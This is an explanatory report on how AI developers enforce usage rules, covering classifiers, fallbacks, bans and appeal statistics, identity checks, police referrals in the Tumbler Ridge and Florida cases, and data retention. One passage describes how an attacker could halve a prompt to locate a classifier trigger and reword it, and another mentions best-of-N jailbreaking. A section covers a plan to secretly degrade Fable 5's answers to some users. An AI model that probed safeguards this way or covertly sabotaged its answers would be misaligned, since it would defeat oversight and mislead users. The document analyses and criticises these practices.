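Users don't necessarily go through these steps in order. According to OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026), the company considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. A user could therefore lose their account for a first offence if it is serious enough.

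### Changes to a single answer

Added instructions are the hardest enforcement step for a user to notice. Suppose someone asks Claude to write to a former partner who has blocked their number. A classifier flags possible harassment, and the system adds an instruction not to help with unwanted contact. Claude then suggests leaving the person alone, and the user can't tell whether it would have given that advice without the instruction.

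A fallback is easier to notice, but how it works depends on the product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says that the web, desktop and mobile apps automatically pass a flagged request to the latest Opus model and show the user which model answered. The API, which developers use to connect their own software to Claude, has no automatic fallback by default. It blocks the request and returns a reason in a fixed category that the software can read. Developers can then write code to try another model, or ask Anthropic to switch models for them. This default seems sensible, because a program might otherwise use answers from a weaker model for weeks before its owner noticed.

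Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so its *Usage Policy* states that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". People who often run into these blocks for legitimate reasons can apply for adjusted safeguards through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. Blocks may still matter later because Anthropic also looks for patterns of detections across an account.

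Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes a feature in the company's consumer apps that lets Claude itself, rather than a separate classifier, decide when to end a persistently harmful or abusive conversation. Anthropic developed the feature mainly because the company is unsure whether Claude has interests that matter morally. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations when it had the option.

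Claude may end a chat only after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or if the user asks it to. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a chat when someone might be about to hurt themselves or another person. After a chat ends, the user can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, so ending a chat does very little to stop someone looking for malware.

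Ending the chat does suit a rule that Anthropic added in November 2026 against sustained and needless cruelty toward its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that this will remain the main response on Claude.ai and in Claude Code. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the rule doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or model testing. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, points out that the wording doesn't mention bans. However, the rule is part of the general usage policy, and Anthropic can suspend or close an account for any violation of it.

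### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new classifiers for four subjects. One covered cybersecurity, one covered biology and chemistry, and one covered attempts to train another model on Claude's answers. Flags from these three led to a visible response. The fourth covered work on frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models, and Anthropic planned to keep its effects secret.

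Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original plan from the 319-page safety document. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the model less effective. It could alter the prompt, apply a small set of additional trained weights, or use a *steering vector*, a pattern added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. A researcher who asked for code to spread a training run over a thousand chips might have received code that worked but ran slowly, with no sign that a safeguard was responsible.

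Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For a service with 100 million exchanges a day, that would be about 30,000 weakened answers a day. The share of weakened answers could be much higher for the affected organisations than for traffic as a whole. If those organisations together sent 1% of all traffic, Anthropic would be weakening about 3% of their answers.

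Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting this work. It worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems, possibly without equivalent safeguards. Its terms of service also prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to enforce that rule against the people most willing to break it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that a spokesperson later added national security as a reason. For example, Anthropic didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips.

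Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, who called it "shockingly hostile". Critics also feared that the restrictions, especially the secrecy, would hinder academic research. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow work that might conflict with its maker's goals.

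Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He proposed that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. But a competitor using the best model could overtake its maker, which would advance the frontier. The proposal also wouldn't address Anthropic's worry about developers with weaker safeguards.

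Anthropic ended the secrecy on Wednesday, the day after the launch. It apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and that the API would return a reason. By 11 June, it had rewritten the safety document to describe the new behaviour.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so Anthropic has to make it robust, which takes time. Anthropic can target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. It chose the hidden version because it wanted to launch Fable 5 quickly.

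Anthropic kept the restriction on frontier AI work, which Willison would have preferred it to drop entirely. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the original plan a serious mistake but thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to let others use the model for this work, even if some are competitive.

### How much to tell a flagged user

Anthropic's argument for secrecy has some merit, because even a simple notice gives an attacker information. Suppose a prompt has 64 sentences and one of them triggers the classifier. If the attacker learns only whether each attempt was flagged, they can send half the sentences and keep halving the part that contains the trigger. They would find the sentence in six attempts. Then they could reword it until the classifier stopped flagging it.

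About half of those probing attempts would raise flags on the attacker's account, so a developer that watches for repeated flags could notice the attack. An attacker with many accounts could spread the attempts among them, which is one reason Anthropic prohibits using multiple accounts to avoid detection.

Secrecy may also fail against the people it is meant to stop. A well-funded AI company could give Fable 5 problems with known answers and measure whether it did worse on chip design than on similar engineering problems. A graduate student with one project probably couldn't run that test, and would be more likely to blame a poor answer on the model or their own prompt.

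Honest users lose much less time to a false positive if they get a notice. Someone who sees a fallback can rephrase the request, use another tool or apply for adjusted access. Suppose this takes five minutes, while a hidden safeguard leads to two eight-hour days of debugging. Each hidden mistake then wastes 192 times as much time. Even with a tenth as many false positives, a hidden classifier would still waste about 19 times as much of honest users' time in total.

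The secrecy also affects people whose requests never trigger the classifier. If a developer announces that it sometimes weakens answers but doesn't say which ones, anyone who gets a poor answer on a related subject has reason to wonder whether the developer weakened it. Researchers who compare models wouldn't be able to tell whether a low score reflected the model's ability or the safeguard.

There is therefore a strong argument for telling users that a safeguard acted, but a weaker one for telling them exactly what triggered it. A notice with the label "cybersecurity" gives a legitimate tester enough information to apply to the right verification programme. If the notice also included the classifier's score, an attacker could see whether each rewording brought the request closer to the threshold, even when every attempt failed. Anthropic's API takes a middle course by returning a category.

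Developers have even more reason to explain a decision when it affects a whole account. Someone who has lost months of saved work needs to know what they are accused of to write a useful appeal. A developer might still withhold some evidence, such as the web address that linked the account to a phishing group, so that the group's other members don't learn how the developer found the account.

### Warnings, limits and identity checks

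OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a notice, not an immediate suspension. Common reasons include harmful content, attempts to bypass safety systems, spam and sharing API keys, the codes that give software access to an account. Further violations can lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation. Users who think a warning is wrong can appeal through a link in the warning email.

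When people appeal, OpenAI asks whether someone else might have used their account and requests details of any charges they don't recognise. For example, a thief might use a stolen API key to produce thousands of phishing messages. The classifier would correctly flag the messages, but OpenAI would warn the account holder rather than the thief.

Developers can limit an account without closing it. Anthropic can *throttle* a user, or slow down or cap their use. OpenAI can stop someone from sharing particular content, or remove a customised version of ChatGPT from its public store. Such limits suit a user who breaks a rule with one feature and uses the rest normally. They can be hard to recognise, since a throttled user may think the service is busy.

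Anthropic has started asking some users to prove who they are. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says a request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks or as part of other safety measures. The user needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and stores the images, but Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

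Identity checks make bans harder to evade. A banned user can open another account with a new email address in minutes, but a new passport is much harder to get. The checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worried about how their data would be stored and what else it might be used for. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data.

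Passing a check doesn't guarantee access. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes complaints from people who lost their accounts after submitting Russian passports. One of them, a paying subscriber in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, reported getting no explanation. Anthropic's published rules restrict access by region and don't list Russian citizenship as a reason for suspension. Nobody has established that the passports caused the bans, and Anthropic had not publicly addressed the complaints.

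According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables accounts that show signs of a user under 18, then emails the user a link to Yoti, an age verification company. Users can submit an ID or let Yoti estimate their age from a selfie, and they get the account back if they pass. Adults who are flagged by mistake have to prove their age, but they at least know what they need to prove.

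Enforcement is less direct when someone uses Claude through another company's product. Suppose a homework app has 50,000 pupils and one of them repeatedly tries to get instructions for a bomb. The app's owner is Anthropic's customer and could lose access to Claude, which would cut off every pupil. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* therefore advises such businesses to warn, throttle or suspend their own users. Businesses can also attach a scrambled user ID to each request. Anthropic can then see that 40 bad requests came from one person without learning the person's name, and the owner can act against that account.

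### The rules behind a ban

Anthropic's policy allows it to warn a user who it suspects "may have violated" the rules, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. This lets it stop an attack before it has proof, but it also makes appeals more important.

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November, five weeks after the company announced it. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that most of the changes clarify existing rules. The company had seen state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. It already prohibited this under several headings, and has now collected the rules in one section on deceptive campaigns.

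That section names fake reviews and *sockpuppets*, invented people presented as independent of each other. It would clearly cover the gardening spammer who posed as forty forum members. It also prohibits networks of supposedly unrelated websites that repeat the same claims to influence search engines or AI answers. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the new policy is more permissive elsewhere. Campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, and the policy no longer lists journalism as a high-risk use.

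Many grounds for a ban have little to do with the content of a conversation. Anthropic's policy prohibits automated account creation, stolen payment cards, unauthorised resale and access from unsupported regions. It also prohibits getting around a ban, whether by opening a new account, switching to another existing one or lending an account to a banned user. Trying to jailbreak Claude without permission is a violation even if the attempt fails.

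### Bans, appeals and overturned decisions

Anthropic publishes its bans, appeals and successful appeals every six months. The percentages in this table come from its rounded figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Overturned as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
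| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold. The numbers are too large for chance to explain the difference. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or it may have become more willing to reverse its decisions. The mix of bans may also have changed. Anthropic doesn't give a breakdown, so these explanations are hard to separate.

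The 10.6% is based on accounts, while a false positive rate is based on exchanges, so the 10.6% is not the error rate of Anthropic's classifiers. More automated checks, a human review or a rule that requires several flags may come between a flag and a ban, so a classifier could make many mistakes that never lead to a ban.

Some bans may not involve a content classifier. Anthropic's reports up to August 2025 mentioned only bans for violations of its usage policy. From January 2026, they also listed bans for breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported regions. Anthropic doesn't say whether it started counting more kinds of bans or just described them more fully, so the earlier and later figures may not be comparable.

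Most banned users never appeal, and about 11 million bans went unchallenged in the latest period. If those bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, Anthropic made about 1.2 million mistakes. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, it made 42,000, or 0.37% of all bans. The actual number is probably between these figures, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. It could be higher if Anthropic often rejects valid appeals.

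Spam accounts could make the overall rate misleadingly low. Suppose software had created 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts, and nobody appealed those bans. All the appeals would then come from the other 1.4 million accounts, and Anthropic would have reversed 3% of the bans on them. A real person with an ordinary account would face a much higher risk of a wrongful ban than the published totals suggest.

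The totals also suggest that people can't have examined every ban closely. From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned an average of about 63,000 accounts a day. At three minutes per account, the time allowed in the earlier staffing example, checking them all would take about 390 full-time reviewers. More likely, software handles the obvious cases and staff concentrate on the others. Tech Times UK describes a message, shared by one Georgian user, which said that staff had confirmed the system's findings, but nobody has verified that the message is genuine.

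Appeals are a much smaller job. About 2,200 arrived each day, and 46 people could handle them at ten minutes each. Staff could realistically read every appeal, although Anthropic's figures don't show whether they do or how long users wait.

Anthropic could learn more about its mistaken bans by reviewing a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed. If staff re-examined 1,000 and found 30 mistakes, the true error rate would probably be between 2% and 4%. At three minutes each, the reviews would take 50 hours. The results would be more useful if Anthropic reported bans for spam, regional restrictions and harmful conversations separately.

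### How OpenAI's procedures compare

OpenAI describes the kinds of action it takes in more detail than Anthropic does, but its transparency page gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. Outsiders therefore can't calculate even the crude percentages available for Anthropic.

After OpenAI acts against a user, it "may" notify them with details and reasons, and it "may" reassess the decision if they appeal. It does commit to reversing the action if the appeal succeeds. On its help page, OpenAI tells people who have lost access but received no email to contact support, which suggests that notices don't always arrive. OpenAI may also take further action against people who misuse the complaints process, which could discourage spam but also deter some people with a reasonable case.

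OpenAI offers separate appeal routes for some decisions under local rules in the UK, Australia and Brazil, so a user's options can depend on where they live.

OpenAI makes a similarly qualified promise to people who report someone else's content, saying it will tell them, "as appropriate", whether it took action. This wording allows for no reply, which is what the Center for Countering Digital Hate found when it counted replies to its reports.

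### What the EU Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) would settle many of these questions if it applied to an entire chatbot service. It regulates companies that carry or store other people's information online, and their duties depend on what each service does.

A *hosting service* stores information at a user's request. Article 17 of the Act requires it to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it restricts their content or suspends or closes their account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule involved, any use of automated tools and how to challenge the decision. The article exempts deceptive commercial content sent in high volume, such as spam from bots.

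An *online platform* is a hosting service that also spreads users' content to the public, as a social network does. Article 20 requires platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Software can't decide these complaints without supervision by qualified staff. Article 21 also lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the company. Very small companies are exempt from the platform duties.

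Article 15 requires public reports on content moderation, normally once a year. The reports must include indicators of the automated tools' accuracy and their possible rate of error. Anthropic's ban figures don't include this information.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai, which the overview doesn't list. The clearest example is web search, where Anthropic and its search provider block web addresses that lead to illegal material or break its policy. Anthropic also mentions user reports and action against accounts in connection with the covered services. It says Claude's safety training also provides protection in the parts of the service outside the Act.

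One plausible reason for this narrow reading is that a private conversation with Claude reaches one person, while the Act's platform duties concern content that reaches the public. The duties of a hosting service are harder to rule out, since Claude.ai stores what users type. But Article 17 concerns information the user provided, and Claude wrote the answer a classifier blocks. The article therefore fits a ban over an uploaded image much better than a fallback in the middle of a reply.

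A European user who loses access over a private chat may therefore be unable to rely on the Act for an explanation or an outside review. Those rights would be much clearer if the user had lost a public social media account.

The Act's standard reporting forms are meant to make it possible to compare companies, but Anthropic says they don't always suit a service like Claude.ai. Anthropic's first report using the forms covers May to December 2025, before the nearly eightfold rise in bans.

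## Reports to police and child-protection bodies

Developers also report some users to outside authorities. US law requires them to report child sexual abuse material they find on their services. They can mostly choose whether to tell the police about other dangers, such as a planned shooting. Such a voluntary report is called a *referral*. Child-protection reports are far more common than referrals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-protection reports for the first half of 2026, while the company made a little over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the following three months.

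### Known images and new ones

When an online service learns of apparent child sexual abuse material, US federal law requires it to tell the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. The law doesn't require services to search for this material, so companies decide how hard to look. In its usage policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Mandatory CSAM Reporting to Authorities*, Anthropic also promises to report AI-generated material and attempts to entice a child into sexual activity.

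Anthropic's main method is the fingerprint matching mentioned earlier. Image-matching systems usually compute the fingerprint from broad features, such as the pattern of light and dark, because an ordinary file checksum changes completely when a single pixel changes. Suppose a fingerprint has 256 bits. A resized copy might differ from the original in 10 of them, while an unrelated image would differ in about 128. A system that allows up to 30 differences would recognise the copy and almost never match an unrelated image.

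Matching can't find an image that nobody has catalogued, such as one newly generated with AI. Anthropic uses a classifier to look for new material, which is more likely to produce mistakes than matching is. If a parent uploads a photo of a toddler's rash to ask what it is, the photo won't match anything in a database, but a classifier might flag it.

Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports from January to June 2026. Matching produced 12,614 of them and the classifier 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254. It also doesn't publish how often the classifier was wrong.

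Anthropic's total has risen quickly, from 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, when it described only matching, to 5,005 in the second half, when it also mentioned classifiers. Matching alone produced 12,614 reports in the latest period, so classifiers explain little of the increase since then. The switch from counting pieces of content to counting reports probably doesn't explain it either, if Anthropic's reports, like OpenAI's, contain about one piece each. More users or wider scanning seem more likely explanations, but the published totals aren't enough to distinguish these from a real rise in abuse.

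### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Human reviewers then had to decide whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police.

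OpenAI banned the account but made no referral. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. OpenAI had considered alerting the Canadian authorities, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*.

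Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it didn't catch her.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and a teacher before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It found the second account once Van Rootselaar's name was public, and reported that to the police too.

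The June decision depended on the rule the reviewers applied. A more accurate classifier wouldn't have changed the decision, since the existing one had already brought the account to a reviewer. OpenAI has since adopted the flexible criteria described earlier, which don't require a stated target, weapon or time. O'Leary wrote in the 26 February letter that under these criteria the company would refer the June account if it discovered the account today.

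O'Leary also writes in the letter that OpenAI began revising its criteria "several months ago", apparently before the attack. She doesn't say whether staff reviewed earlier bans at that point. If they had applied the new criteria to old cases, the police might have heard about Van Rootselaar before February.

OpenAI promised Canada a direct contact for its police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use for violence. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month. Survivors filed another 30 around the start of September, arguing that OpenAI should have called the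 police when it closed the account (The New York Times, 2026).

Nobody can know whether a call would have prevented the killings. The police would have had eight months to act, but they might have found no crime to charge and no legal reason to keep watching her.

### A referral that led to an arrest

A Florida case ended differently. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst, began writing to ChatGPT in March 2026 about a breakup. He was soon writing about raping and killing his former girlfriend, and OpenAI alerted the FBI. The fullest account, IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), draws on reporting by *USA Today*.

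In May, federal agents gave the county sheriff's office two months of Zhou's messages. By then, he was also threatening the woman's family. An officer who read the messages thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. The police went to check on the woman, who had saved screenshots of the harassing and threatening messages Zhou sent her. Police arrested Zhou that month. On 13 August, he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. In return, he received eight years' probation, with no prison sentence and no felony conviction on his record.

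This is good evidence that a referral can get help to someone in danger, but weaker evidence that OpenAI prevented a murder. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that Zhou told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but that his lawyer later said he owned none. The referral was also slow to reach the people who could act on it. Zhou had written that he would kill her by the end of the month. If he wrote this in March, as the article suggests, his deadline had passed weeks before the sheriff's office received the messages.

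The case also doesn't test OpenAI's looser criteria. Zhou named a target, a weapon and a deadline, so the case would probably have met much stricter criteria. The harder cases are those like Tumbler Ridge, where reviewers saw something disturbing but no clear plan.

The sheriff's office received only what Zhou had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. In Brazil, a farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed on conversations about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. His lawyer, who says the farmer is not guilty, complains that investigators also received only his client's side of the conversation. The replies could help show whether a message such as "I'll be waiting in the car park with the gun" is a plan or the next line of a crime story that ChatGPT was helping to write. Anthropic's exchange classifier evaluates requests and answers together for much the same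 reason, and a police officer deciding whether to arrest someone needs both even more.

### More than 200 referrals, out of how many?

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September, and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figures for earlier quarters and didn't say which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests. The only evidence OpenAI gave that the referrals worked was links to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

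That is a little over two referrals a day. With the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in October 2025, it would be about one referral for every four million users over the quarter. Referrals are rare, but the rate doesn't show whether OpenAI refers too many people or too few.

A more useful denominator would be the number of cases that reviewers investigated as possible threats. If they investigated 400 and referred 200, the threshold is low and the police probably receive many false alarms. If they investigated 20,000, the threshold is high, and OpenAI never told the police about 19,800 people who seemed worrying enough to investigate. Outsiders would also need to know what the police found, and whether anyone OpenAI decided not to refer later attacked somebody.

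OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026 and include anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

### What Anthropic may disclose

Anthropic revised its rules on voluntary disclosure in a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. ConductAtlas shows the old and new wording side by side. The old policy already let Anthropic disclose personal data if it determined this was necessary to protect someone's health and safety. The new one requires a "good-faith belief" that disclosure is "reasonably necessary", and it lists law enforcement as a possible recipient. The permitted purposes now include preventing serious harm to people or property and addressing illegal activity.

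The new wording covers a user's plan to burn down an empty warehouse, which the old safety clause didn't clearly cover because the plan threatens property rather than a person. The practical difference may be small, since the old policy also let Anthropic disclose data wherever the law allowed it. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* presents the change as added clarity and says that it applies only to consumer accounts.

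Anthropic's wording is broader than OpenAI's test of an "imminent and credible" risk to others, since it doesn't require the harm to be imminent. But a privacy policy only describes what a company may do, and Anthropic's transparency page has no count of voluntary reports about violence, so it's impossible to tell whether Anthropic makes more or fewer of them than OpenAI.

If the authorities ask first, Anthropic normally requires a valid legal order, except in an emergency that threatens imminent death or physical harm.

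### What a lower threshold would cost

The case for referring more people is that a company may be the only one that knows about a planned attack, and a wasted police visit is much less serious than a death. But far more people write about violence than commit it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's reviewers examine 20,000 alarming accounts in a year, and that 20 of the users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, the developer refers 200 users to the police, including 8 of the future attackers. Under a looser rule, it refers 4,000, including 16. The looser rule gives the police a chance to stop eight more attackers, but they also receive reports on 3,792 more people who wouldn't have attacked anyone, or 474 for each extra attacker.

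Whether this is worthwhile depends heavily on what the police do. If an officer calls 474 people and offers help, preventing one killing seems well worth it. If armed officers turn up at 474 homes, some of them belonging to people in a mental health crisis, the visits could get someone killed. The developer doesn't control how the police respond, particularly when the FBI passes a case to another country. Some of the 474 might also deserve police attention whether or not they would have killed anyone. Zhou, for example, had stalked and threatened his former girlfriend.

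Referrals may also discourage people from talking to ChatGPT. The practice has been public since at least September 2025, when *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* (Apostol, 2025) reported it. Someone with frightening thoughts about hurting a relative might now say nothing and never see ChatGPT's suggestion to call a crisis line. Someone planning an attack might switch to an open model on their own computer, where no company can see the conversation. These effects are hard to measure because people who stay away leave no messages.

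A company that decides alone also faces more legal risk from failing to refer someone than from referring someone by mistake. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits over an account it didn't refer. Someone it refers by mistake may never learn why the police came, so they are much less likely to sue. After a case like Tumbler Ridge, this imbalance could push a company to refer almost anyone who worries it. An outside body could check for this by reviewing a random sample of decisions, including cases that staff chose not to refer.

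Some responses are less drastic than calling the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). The company also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on seriously hurting someone, and that it may pause an account after several such chats. An alerted parent can lock up a gun or call a doctor without giving the child a police record, but the alert doesn't help if the parent is the target.

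### Whether the law should require referrals

Bill C-34, which the Canadian government introduced on 10 June 2026, would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and chatbots, as Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) explains. Chatbot companies would have a duty to act responsibly and would need crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). But the bill doesn't require them to report violent content to the police. British Columbia had asked for that requirement, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, criticised the omission, as Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports.

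In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a brief for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Owen and Hayes want Canada to regulate chatbots but warn against relying mainly on mandatory reports. They argue that requiring reports would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits poorly with Canada's constitutional rights. They add that the rule would apply only once harm was imminent, whereas better design might prevent the situation from developing. The second argument is a good reason to do more than require reports, but not a reason to leave them out, because reports could still help when better design fails to prevent the danger.

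Even without a reporting duty, the bill could lead to more referrals. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear obligations, backed by penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, would encourage companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. This seems plausible, although a regulator could reduce the pressure by stating which cases it expects companies to report.

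The Tumbler Ridge case became more contentious in September, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the killer. Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it wasn't clear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). By 5 December, the committee studying the bill had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

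Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The article doesn't require the threat to be imminent, so it could cover cases that OpenAI's test leaves out. But as with the Act's rules on bans, it's unclear how far the duty extends to private conversations with a chatbot.

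U.S. courts may have to decide whether AI companies have a similar duty. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss it, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The first argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had reviewed the account.

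## What is stored, who can read it, and privacy

A live classifier can score an answer, act on the score and discard both within seconds, but much of what happens after a flag requires stored records. A reviewer needs the messages around the flagged one, and when a user appeals a ban, someone has to reread the conversation that led to it. Developers also need records to search past traffic for new jailbreaks.

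A developer could store less by keeping only a count of flags for each account. That count might be enough to catch *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. Some of the variations would probably trigger a classifier. But the count wouldn't catch the user in the earlier example who spread requests for ransomware over three days, if none of those requests was flagged.

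To catch that user, the system has to keep some information about what the requests contained, as Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and their business customers argued mostly about who should hold that information and who should be able to read it.

### How long conversations last

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations |
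|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans, training use off | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Claude consumer plans, training use on | Up to 5 years | Text up to 2 years or longer, scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic's most capable models, business customers | 30 days by default | Longer during a safety investigation |
| OpenAI's API, default settings | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |

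The retention periods for ordinary consumer chats are the ones Anthropic published in October 2025. For ChatGPT's business plans, OpenAI lets the customer or its users decide how long to keep conversations, and removes deleted ones within 30 days. All these periods can be longer if the law requires it.

The two-year period for Claude applies when Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as violating the usage policy, so a false flag can reduce a user's privacy even if the user never notices it. The published rule could cover every chat the first classifier flags, or only those still flagged after a second check. In the earlier invented example, the first classifier raised 50,900 flags a day. If Anthropic kept all of those exchanges for two years, it would hold about 37 million at any time, 98% of them harmless. If it kept only the 1,355 a day that survived the second check, it would hold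 about a million, of which a little over a third would be harmless.

Scores can also remain for five years after the text is deleted. For example, a classifier might give a history student's questions about a terrorist group a high score for violent extremism. Three years later, the questions may be gone but the score still stored, so nobody could check whether the score was a mistake.

### Staff access and training

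According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read a business customer's retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. This makes it much easier to discover if a reviewer opened a conversation without a good reason, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. Some customers can get copies of these access records.

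A small number of Anthropic employees can access consumer chats for limited purposes, such as enforcing the usage policy or auditing safety systems, according to the paper on the company's research tool Clio, discussed below.

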